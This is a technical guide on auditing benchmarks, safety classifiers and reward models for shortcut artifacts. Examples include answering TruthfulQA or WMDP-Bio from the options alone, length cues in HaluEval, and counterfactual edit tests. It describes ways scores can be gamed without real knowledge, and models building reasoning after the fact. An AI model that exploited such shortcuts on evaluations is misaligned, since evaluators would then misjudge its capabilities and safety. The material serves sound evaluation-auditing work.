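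A refusal is weaker evidence that a response is safe when the response also contains other content. Rao and colleagues count a response as a refusal even if it declines only some of the user's requests and carries out others, so a response they count as a refusal could still contain harmful content. *HarmMetric Eval* handles these cases better by counting a response as harmful if any part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving the harmful goal, however many warnings surround that part. Under this rule, a refusal is evidence of safety only to the extent that it makes harmful content elsewhere in the response less likely.

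The lack of a refusal is even weaker evidence of harm. In WildGuardMix, 22% of the non-refusals to harmful prompts are harmless. Refusal wording can also appear in an ordinary answer. Rao and colleagues give the example of a response that says it can't provide Captain America's social security number because he is fictional, which they count as compliance. Refusing a benign prompt is usually unhelpful but has little bearing on harm, so they label refusal and harm separately.

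Whether a refusal is harmful also depends on how the safety policy defines harm. If the definition includes failing to help someone in danger, a bare refusal to a person asking what to do about an overdose could count as harmful.

To estimate how much of the signal is legitimate, an auditor can collect responses with refusal wording from the system the classifier will monitor and have people label the full responses. If none of 300 is harmful, the true rate is probably below 1%, and the near-perfect link in WildGuardMix is realistic for that system. But overall accuracy would still barely reflect how the classifier handles responses that mix a refusal with harmful content, because they would be so rare. The auditor should collect enough of these to report the classifier's error rate on them separately.

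## Testing multiple-choice safety benchmarks with the question hidden

Some safety benchmarks ask a model to pick the right answer from a short list. TruthfulQA uses this format to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, and WMDP-Bio uses it to test for biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The obvious partial-input baseline for these benchmarks is a model given the options but not the question.

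### Why the options give the answer away

Question writers tend to qualify the correct option or add detail to make it defensible, so it is often longer than the wrong options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options.

In TruthfulQA, the main clue to the true answer is denial. Many of the questions tend to elicit a myth, and the true answer often denies it. In the two-option version, about 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

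Right and wrong options can also have different authors. In HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks with the questions removed. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

### The decision tree for TruthfulQA

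TruthfulQA (2021) was designed mainly to test answers that models write in their own words, so each of its 817 questions has several true and false reference answers, many of them paraphrases of each other. Its multiple-choice version, which has one true answer and several false ones per question, inherited these paraphrases.

TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on this version with the question hidden. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who did the audit with Mark Kurzeja.) Random guessing would score 22.4%. The tree uses two rules:

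1. Discard any answer that implies another answer on the list. Only one answer can be correct, and if the first were true, the second would be true as well.
2. Pick the odd one out.

It applies each rule and guesses among the answers left by the one that eliminates more. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. The options are a plain no, a plain yes, a claim that miracles allow it, and a claim that Jesus did it. The last two imply the plain yes, so the first rule leaves two answers. The second rule leaves only the plain no, which is correct.

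The 79.6% figure comes from labelling 256 questions by hand to see where each rule worked. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, the tree scored 66.6%, which is a better estimate of what a program could achieve. The hand labels for the first rule also contained a logical error, so 79.6% may be slightly too high.

### The two-option version

A new version of TruthfulQA, released in response, pairs one true answer with one false answer. The false answer was chosen by hand to express the misconception and is meant to match the true one in length and format. With only two options, neither of the tree's rules helps much.

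The benchmark's creators also argued that past results were probably still valid, because models scored similarly on the old and new versions and nearly all did better on the new one. They reasoned that if the extra options had helped models find the answer, capable models should have done better on the old version.

That comparison leaves out the difference in chance levels. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options but about 69% on the old version. Shortcuts could therefore add up to 11 points to its old score without raising it above the new one. The creators had a better argument for their own early results. Their original code scored each answer separately, so a model couldn't compare the options. Other researchers later began showing models the whole list, which makes both rules possible.

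The new version still has the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer popular benchmarks' questions without seeing the questions. According to Namjoo and colleagues, the paper's fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA from the answer options alone. The paper recommends dropping the options, letting models answer freely, and having another language model compare each answer with a reference.

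But the 83% doesn't show how much of the success comes from artifacts. One true answer in TruthfulQA is that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system. This is a complete claim, so a model trained on some biology can identify it as true without the question.

### Six features that can't check facts

To exclude that kind of knowledge, Namjoo and colleagues used a baseline that can't understand the answers at all. It receives six numbers for each answer:

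- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- its rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- its variety of vocabulary, meaning distinct words divided by total words

A logistic regression correctly labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers in the two-option version, with an AUROC of 0.715. This version has 790 pairs because 27 of the original questions lack a suitable false answer. The regression was trained and tested with five-fold cross-validation that kept both answers to a question in the same fold. In a permutation test that swapped the labels within pairs, the AUROC averaged 0.497, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached 0.715.

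If answers to the same question differ as much as answers to different questions, the regression would pick the true answer from a pair about 71 or 72% of the time.

Most of the signal comes from negation. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowers it only to 0.707. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and none of the false ones.

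Some of this signal is legitimate, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, because denying a myth is often the right response. But a model could score well by denying everything, including things that are true. To test this, they had a language model write 131 new pairs with the clues reversed. The true answer was a plain positive statement, while the false one opened with a negation and contained a hedge. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, using the internal states of nine language models. The Llama-3.2-3B classifier got only 26.7% of the reversed pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to associate denial with truth.

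### HaluEval and MedHallu

The same six features worked even better on two benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, they reached an AUROC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and without the length-related features the AUROC falls to 0.544. An earlier audit by TurnTrout had warned against using HaluEval. In that audit, labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5.

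Benchmarks that reuse the data have the same problem. HaluBench's 14,900 test examples include 10,000 from HaluEval, and the six features give an AUROC of 0.971 on those 10,000.

MedHallu's AUROC of 0.821 doesn't come from length alone. The dataset's correct answers are conclusions from medical research papers, while a language model wrote the hallucinated ones. The regression may therefore be learning to distinguish researchers' prose from a model's. A hallucination detector trained on such data could learn the same distinction. That would be of little use in practice, where a model writes both the true and the false answers.

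### Pruning the leaky pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also offer a repair, Audit-Prune, which removes pairs until the six features can barely predict the labels. It scores each pair i by how strongly it reinforces the pattern in the whole dataset:

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_(i,f)|, summed over the features f where Δz_(i,f) has the same sign as the dataset's average gap

Here Δz_(i,f) is the true answer's value for feature f minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, and β_f is the regression's weight for that feature. For example, suppose true answers in a dataset tend to have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. If the true answer in one pair has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the false answer but 0.5 standard deviations fewer words, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Word count adds nothing because the true answer is shorter, which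 goes against the general pattern.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a target AUROC, in this case 0.53, and start with all the pairs.
2. Fit the regression and score every pair.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the regression, recalculate the scores, and measure the AUROC again with cross-validation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the AUROC is at or below the target.
6. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that don't push the AUROC above the target. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

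On TruthfulQA, this keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the last step put back, and the AUROC falls to 0.528. Refitting matters because the pattern changes as pairs are removed. Removing pairs in a fixed order, based on their initial scores, never got the AUROC below 0.583.

A low score after pruning is weaker evidence than a low score on untouched data, because the algorithm selected the pairs so that these six features would fail to predict the labels. Other features, or a fine-tuned language model, could still predict them. AFLite, an older method, removes the pairs that a classifier can most easily predict from numerical representations of the text. At 476 pairs, it leaves an AUROC of 0.603, but this comparison calls for the same caution because AFLite wasn't designed to make these six features less predictive.

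Pruning largely preserved the ranking of 14 open-weight models. The rank correlation between the pruned and full versions was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Fifty random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. Pruning could lower the correlation somewhat without making the benchmark worse, since some models may have relied on the shortcut more than others.

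The mix of topics changed more. At least one pair remained in every category, but politics was left with 1 of 10 and superstitions with 6 of 22, while general misconceptions still had 78 of 100. Anyone interested in a particular topic would need to check how many of its questions remain.

Training on the pruned pairs also significantly raised accuracy on the pairs with reversed clues for five of the nine classifiers. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training it on a random subset of 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gain. But 45.0% is still no better than guessing, and the test reversed the same kinds of clue that the pruning had targeted.

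### Three models guess on WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology, then used WMDP-Bio to check that the models lacked this knowledge. They had reason to worry about shortcuts, because a model that could guess from the options would get a score that overstated its knowledge.

They showed three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. They removed those and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

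All three models could have answered some of the 405 questions correctly by luck. If each model guessed at random and independently, all three would be right with a probability of 0.25³, or 1 in 64, which gives about 20 questions. But their guesses are unlikely to be independent, because the models learned from similar text and probably share habits, such as favouring the longest option or the same letter when unsure. If they always made the same random guess, all three would be right on a quarter of the questions, or about 318. We therefore can't tell from the count how many of the 405 were lucky. Each model's accuracy of over 50% is better evidence that the options contain clues.

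The remaining 868 questions also contain clues. Excluding the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, the models were right on about 34, 29 and 27% of the rest. A model that only guessed would score slightly below 25% on these, because the exclusion removes some of its correct guesses, so some signal remains. An auditor could measure it with a fourth model that wasn't used to select the questions.

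The filtered models' results also raise doubts about calling the 405 questions shortcuts. The table shows accuracy with the questions visible.

| Training data | All questions (%) | The 405 removed (%) | The 868 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The strong filter lowered the model's score on the 405 questions by 24 points, half of its lead over chance, and the weak filter removed about a third of that lead. Filtering out biology should have had little effect on these questions if test-taking tricks were enough to answer them. On the other 868 questions, both filters removed roughly half of the lead. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised its score on the 868 questions by only about 2 points,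 about as much as it raised the unfiltered model's score.

So the 405 questions seem to depend a good deal on biology. One asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option describes copying a genome made of RNA segments, which someone who knows the subject could connect with influenza without reading the question. That option is also the longest, so we can't tell from the three models' success which clue they used.

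### Is inferring the question cheating?

This ambiguity leads to an objection to the whole method. A capable model may work out the missing question from the options and then answer it, which requires knowledge and reasoning. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested this by asking models to write the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. They examined 43 cases on ARC, a science benchmark, in which LLaMA-2 had chosen correctly and its invented question made sense. The invented question matched the original in 42% of them. They concluded that models can sometimes infer the question, but that this can't fully explain their success.

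Newer models are better at answering with the question hidden. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read some of the reasoning they produced. Some of it used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly.

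That contrast could arise because inferring the question leads a model to the right answer, or because the model picks an option using a shortcut and then invents a question to fit it. If the option is correct, the invented question will tend to resemble the real one. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, although the reasoning in this study passed some standard checks. The study also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmark in training, though none of the guessed questions matched an original exactly.

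### How BenchMarker separates the two

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. GPT-5 also compares the guessed question with the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is correct and the guessed question doesn't match the original. GPT-5's decisions about whether questions matched agreed with human judgements 82% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61.

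The second condition makes a large difference on TruthfulQA. The three models got 83% of the questions right from the options alone, but BenchMarker reports shortcuts in only 6%. The shortcut rate was 12% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 31% on HellaSwag. Removing the flagged questions from all 12 benchmarks didn't change the ranking of ten language models.

The 6% probably underestimates how many TruthfulQA questions have exploitable options. BenchMarker has the model choose an answer before guessing the question, so the model can choose by a shortcut and reconstruct the question afterwards. Reconstruction is especially easy on TruthfulQA because the answers often repeat the question's wording. If a model picks "No, water cannot be turned into wine" because it opens with "No", it can still guess the question perfectly, and BenchMarker will count the choice as legitimate. The six-feature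 regression can't infer questions, yet it clearly beats chance on the two-option version.

Memorisation could have the same effect. BenchMarker's separate check for leaked questions found 47% of its TruthfulQA sample online. A model that remembered a question from its training data would produce a match, which BenchMarker would count as successful inference.

Asking the model to guess the question first, in a separate conversation, would stop it from building the question around an answer it had already given. The model could still favour one option without saying so, so editing the options is a more direct test. In an example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the hidden question asks how to demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that it was the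 only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle because it now looked like the odd one out.

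## Deciding what the score shows and whether a trained model uses the shortcut

A dataset can contain artifacts even when its partial-input score is near chance. If the score is high, a model trained on the full input still doesn't necessarily use those artifacts.

### Artifacts that no single part contains

Feng and colleagues built a dataset with an artifact that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can find. They added one code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). Together, the two words determine the label:

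| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model given both words can look up the label without understanding either sentence. In the extreme case where the dataset contains only these nine combinations, a baseline given one word gets a third of the labels right, while a full-input model can get all of them right.

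Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, compared with 88.28% for the full input. The gain amounts to 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and adding the word "camera" correctly switched the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction. Similar training examples paired premises about children smiling at a camera with hypotheses that a child was crying.

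Feng and colleagues call the extra signal an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is plausible for "camera". But if the last noun is "beach" and the hypothesis puts a man on a beach, the noun is real evidence for entailment, so some of the 4.5-point gain is probably legitimate.

The same problem affects datasets that developers build to defeat such baselines. The developers of SWAG, a multiple-choice test, chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT then solved the dataset easily when given the full input. BERT may have learned the task, but Feng and colleagues point out that the filtering couldn't rule out artifacts that the simple classifiers had missed.

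### When length and prompt type matter only together

A pattern in preference data can stay hidden in the same way. In the earlier example, annotators favour long answers to coding questions and short answers to casual messages. Suppose the data has 500 pairs of each type and every pair fits this pattern.

| What the baseline sees | Coding pairs right | Casual pairs right | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
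| Lengths only (longer wins) | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| Prompt only (guesses) | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Lengths and type of prompt | 500 | 500 | 100 |

A baseline may miss the shortcut even if its inputs include both features. Let d be the difference in length between the first and second response, and let t be 1 for coding and −1 for casual messages. A logistic regression of the form σ(w₁d + w₂t) adds the two features, so length must have the same effect for both types of prompt. If the order of the responses is random and the differences in length have the same distribution for both types, this regression can't beat 50% on these pairs. Adding a product term, w₃td, lets the effect of length change direction with the prompt, and accuracy rises to 100%. A decision tree or a fine-tuned language model could learn the combination without a product term.

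Real patterns are weaker than this one. If it held for only 70% of each type of pair, a baseline using length alone would still score 50%, and one using length and prompt type would score 70%. RewardBench 2 shows signs of something similar. Ravuru and Srivastava found that lists are associated with rejected responses in its Focus subset, while section headers are associated with chosen responses in its Factuality subset. A baseline that counted formatting marks across the whole benchmark could miss these patterns because they could cancel out. Ravuru and Srivastava found both by searching each subset separately, and an auditor can do the same with each type of prompt.

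A low score therefore rules out a usable signal only for the slice and the kind of model that the auditor tested, and only if the test set was large enough. From a score of 50%, the auditor can conclude that logistic regression on word counts found no signal, but not that length doesn't affect the labels.

### Models that use the context anyway

A high score shows that the label is predictable from the partial input, but only testing a full-input model can show whether it relies on that signal.

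Srikanth and Rudinger ran such a test on SNLI, where their hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 70% and their full-input RoBERTa 91%. They selected examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote 300 premises by hand to change the correct label. One hypothesis reads, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." Changing the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

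The table shows the full-input model's accuracy on the edited examples, where its old answers would nearly always be wrong.

| Original label | New label: entailment (%) | New label: neutral (%) | New label: contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, so the model usually used the premise even where the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the original label. The clear exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where artifacts in the neutral hypotheses, such as added purposes, may have overridden the premise.

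The edited examples were also hard for people, so the drop from 91% to 73% doesn't measure reliance on artifacts. The two authors' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, or about 85% agreement if chance agreement was one-third. The bag-of-words model scored only 16% despite receiving both sentences. Its score is low partly because the selected examples were ones it had originally got right, but it still shows what strong reliance on word cues looks like.

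### Examples where the cue points to the wrong label

The easiest way for an auditor to test whether a model relies on a cue is to compare the model's accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right label with its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong one. This test doesn't require editing any examples.

*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) did this with phrases from SNLI hypotheses that appeared with one label more than 80% of the time in training. For example, 82.7% of hypotheses with the word "no" were contradictions. But a hypothesis about a man "with no chest hair" is entailed by a premise about a bare-chested man, so "no" points to the wrong label in that example. BERT scored 98.2% when all such phrases in a hypothesis pointed to the right label and 71.2% when they all pointed to the wrong one. RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

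Those gaps suggest that the model relies on the cue, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. The auditor can check by looking at which wrong label the model predicts. In a three-label task, a model that relies on the cue should predict the cue's label in most of its errors. If the examples are hard for other reasons, the errors are less likely to favor that label.

When there are only two possible answers, every error on an example where the cue is wrong agrees with the cue. Yang and colleagues tested this on EmoPrefer with the rule "choose the description from the system that usually wins", which was wrong on 552 of 1,625 pairs. On those pairs, trained judges chose the rule's answer 63 to 80% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. If F1 is treated as accuracy, a judge that followed the rule on 80% of those pairs but scored about 66 overall must have been right on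 roughly 90% of the other pairs.

Two Qwen models that had never trained on EmoPrefer's labels also agreed with the rule 64% and 67% of the time. They probably share some of the annotators' stylistic preferences. A model can therefore rely on a cue it didn't learn from the dataset under audit.

A model that does the task should score well on both the misleading examples and the rest, so a good score on the misleading ones alone doesn't prove that it avoids the shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained one audio-visual judge with a penalty for tracking length or source. It scored 58.4 on the 552 misleading pairs but only 46.2 overall, because it had started to favor answers that went against the cue.

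Labelling mistakes can also create a gap. Suppose a cue agrees with the true preference in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 15% of all pairs at random. The recorded label then contradicts the cue in 29% of pairs:

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.17 + 0.12 = 0.29

Of the pairs that contradict the cue, 41% are mislabelled. A perfect model would therefore score 59% on them and 96% on the rest without using the cue. Before interpreting a gap between the two scores, the auditor should have several people relabel a sample of the pairs that contradict the cue. This matters for EmoPrefer because each of these pairs had only one annotator.

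To check whether a reward model favours length, the auditor can test it on pairs where the shorter response was labelled better. To check whether a safety classifier treats an apology as a sign of safety, the auditor can test it on harmful responses that contain one. Some datasets have too few such examples, so the auditor has to make them. In WildGuardMix, for instance, no response labelled as a refusal is also labelled harmful.

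### Replacing one part of the input

Elazar and colleagues made test examples automatically by swapping part of the input instead of deleting it. When a model had labelled a pair entailment or contradiction, they replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, which usually made neutral the right answer. They measured how often the model changed its answer, and used similar tests for other tasks.

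On MultiNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. The full-input models changed their answers only 47 to 82% of the time on that dataset. On the reading test SQuAD2.0, they changed their answers about 98 to 99% of the time, even though partial-input baselines on the reading datasets beat the most common answer by 32 points or more.

Examples in a prompt can have the same effect as training. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of the altered MultiNLI pairs when given only instructions, but on 62.0% after seeing three worked examples of each label. Its ordinary accuracy improved with the examples, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this drop.

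The test depends on knowing the right answer after the swap. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 altered examples from each dataset and found that the label changed as expected in 92 to 100% of them for the datasets they kept. They dropped SNLI because the label changed as expected in only 70%. SNLI's premises are image captions, and many describe a man, a woman or a child, so a random premise can still contradict the hypothesis. The problem is worse for preference pairs, because a random prompt often leaves no correct ranking of the two responses.

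A model can also pass by using a different shortcut, such as answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words. A random premise will remove the overlap, so the answer will change. A model may fail only because its training data contained no unrelated sentence pairs, since workers wrote each MultiNLI hypothesis for a particular premise.

### Editing the cue, with a neutral control

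A more precise test changes only the suspected cue. For reward models, *DynaCF* (2026) starts with the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It changes surface properties of the chosen response, such as formatting or tone, and calculates the margin again:

m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

m′ = r(x, edited chosen) − r(x, rejected)

It then records the size of the change, |m − m′|, and counts a preference flip if m′ is below zero. An auditor should instead record the change with its sign, so that random disturbances from editing cancel out rather than add up. The auditor should also count flips only where m was positive, because otherwise a pair that the model had already ranked wrongly can count as a flip.

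The signed change still combines the effect of the cue with the effects of the editor's other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant, and vice versa. The opening letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, so beginning with a vowel appeared to lower the score.

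Their solution was to rewrite each review twice. One review scored −7.6 with its typos. The first rewrite changed the opening and also corrected the spelling, and it scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored the original opening but kept the corrected spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

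The second rewrite is a neutral control, a version the same editor has rewritten without removing the cue. An auditor can also make one by asking for a paraphrase that keeps the cue. If removing a list lowers a score by 0.8 and a neutral paraphrase lowers it by 0.5, the estimated effect of the list is 0.3. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make their wordy and concise answers.

Double rewriting works if the editor's side effects are the same in both directions of the edit, and if they change the reward by the same amount whether or not the cue is present. Typo correction is a side effect that fits the first condition well. The side effects of changing length may not, because an editor can add facts when it lengthens a response and lose them when it shortens one.

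Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length with double rewriting than by comparing the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from such comparisons. The same objection applies to the correlations between score and length that Singhal and colleagues report, since the longer answers may have said more. Singhal and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence that length affected the outcome.

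Testing both directions gives further protection. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored one, which should lower its score. An editor that polishes every response it edits would pass the first test but tend to fail the second. When GPT-4o proposed features to explain one reward model's choices, 46% passed when added, 44% passed when removed, and only 36% passed both.

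### UNMASK step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, searches for artifacts and tests whether a classifier uses them. Its main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI.

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o corrects it. After removing duplicates, the pipeline had 172 of the original 625 proposals left.
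3. The same statistical tests as on RewardBench 2 keep patterns that are associated with a label. The pipeline selects the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
4. The pipeline finds examples where a pattern is present but its associated label is wrong. The pattern goes forward only if the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
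5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code checks the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited example without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
6. The pipeline calculates the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

It concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. The table shows five of the ten patterns and gives the change for BERT where the two models' results differ.

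| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
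| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

UNMASK confirmed the same nine patterns for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa in all three training runs. A pattern's strength in the dataset was a poor predictor of its effect on the models. Simple word overlap had a much lower odds ratio than most of the contradiction patterns but the largest effect.

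The last row isn't good evidence that the models ignore a pattern, though Ravuru and Srivastava use it that way. Its average change is almost as large as the one for negation, but it comes from 27 examples, compared with 421 for negation. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that RoBERTa ignores the three patterns only BERT uses is better, since RoBERTa's average changes for them were below 3 points.

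A yes-or-no verdict can also hide a large difference between models. According to UNMASK, BERT and RoBERTa both use word overlap. The HANS test set includes sentence pairs where overlap is misleading. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", though the words are the same. On such pairs, BERT averaged about 10% accuracy and RoBERTa about 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

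For sentiment classifiers, UNMASK confirmed none of the 5 patterns on SST-2 and none of the 8 on IMDB, two sets of film reviews. The patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and removing them changed the average probability by less than 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment that the label records, so a test for shortcuts shouldn't flag them.

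The result shows only that the classifiers could make the same predictions without the particular words that were removed, not that they ignore these words. If an edit removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive, other positive words must remain, and a confident classifier's prediction will probably not change. The test also used a single training run of one model.

### What can go wrong when a language model makes the edits

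UNMASK has no neutral control, so some of the measured change may come from editing in general. An edit that makes an example slightly less clear can lower a classifier's confidence even if the cue is irrelevant.

The edits can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and found that 5 had shifted the meaning, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If all five had fully changed the label, a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label would have fallen by about 10 points, more than the effect measured for negation. The actual drop from changed labels was probably smaller, since these were borderline cases. RoBERTa's output also barely changed after the edits for three patterns, which suggests that those edits did little general damage.

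An edit may leave the cue in a form that the automatic check misses. In one example, GPT-4o replaced a hypothesis containing "neither" and "no one" with one saying that temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The code counted this as removing negation because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that relies on negation might hardly change its answer, so the test would understate that reliance.

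Removing several cues at once can overstate the effect of each one. When an example contained more than one pattern, GPT-4o tried to remove them all, and UNMASK attributed the whole change to each removed pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured changes as upper bounds. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns passed the test for BERT when GPT-4o removed them together, but only nine passed when it removed one at a time.

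An auditor should have people read a sample of the edits and record whether the correct label stayed the same, whether the cue is gone, and what else changed. The neutral edits need the same check, because a careless paraphrase can remove the cue too.

### Reading the two results together

The baseline's score measures how well the cue predicts the labels, while the reliance test checks whether the trained model uses it. Either result can be positive or negative, so an audit has four possible outcomes. The table applies only if the cue is an artifact. If the cue is legitimate evidence, a model that uses it may be working as intended.

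| Slice predicts the label | Model relies on the cue | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses a shortcut, and its score on this dataset may overstate its ability | BERT and word overlap on MultiNLI |
| Yes | No | The dataset allows cheating, but this model passed the test; another model trained on it might not | Models trained on SQuAD2.0, which nearly always reacted to a replaced part |
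| No | Yes | The model may have learned the cue elsewhere, or the baseline may have missed a combination of features | Safety judges that prefer an identical answer with an apology, when the correct verdict is a tie |
| Little or no signal | No | The audit found no problem with this slice, but other slices and stronger baselines could still reveal one | RTE, where a hypothesis-only model beat the most common label by only 10.5 points and full-input models changed their answers at least 97% of the time |

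## Changing the data or the training after a shortcut is found

When an audit shows that a model relies on an artifact, the developer can add examples, change how much each example counts, or change what the training rewards. All of these can remove legitimate signal along with the artifact.

### Adding examples that break the correlation

The most direct repair is to add examples in which the cue doesn't predict the label, as the more varied safe responses in Aegis2.0 did for refusals. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, automated this for preference data by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. They label the new pairs as follows:

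- If only one response was written for the prompt, that response wins, even if it was the rejected one in its original pair.
- If neither response was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Suppose chosen responses often contain bold type. In the new pairs, many of these responses appear under the wrong prompt and are labelled as rejected, so bold type appears in rejected responses too. The developer doesn't need to know about the bold type for this to work. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. The model trained with the extra pairs was less likely to favour responses with that phrase than one trained without them.

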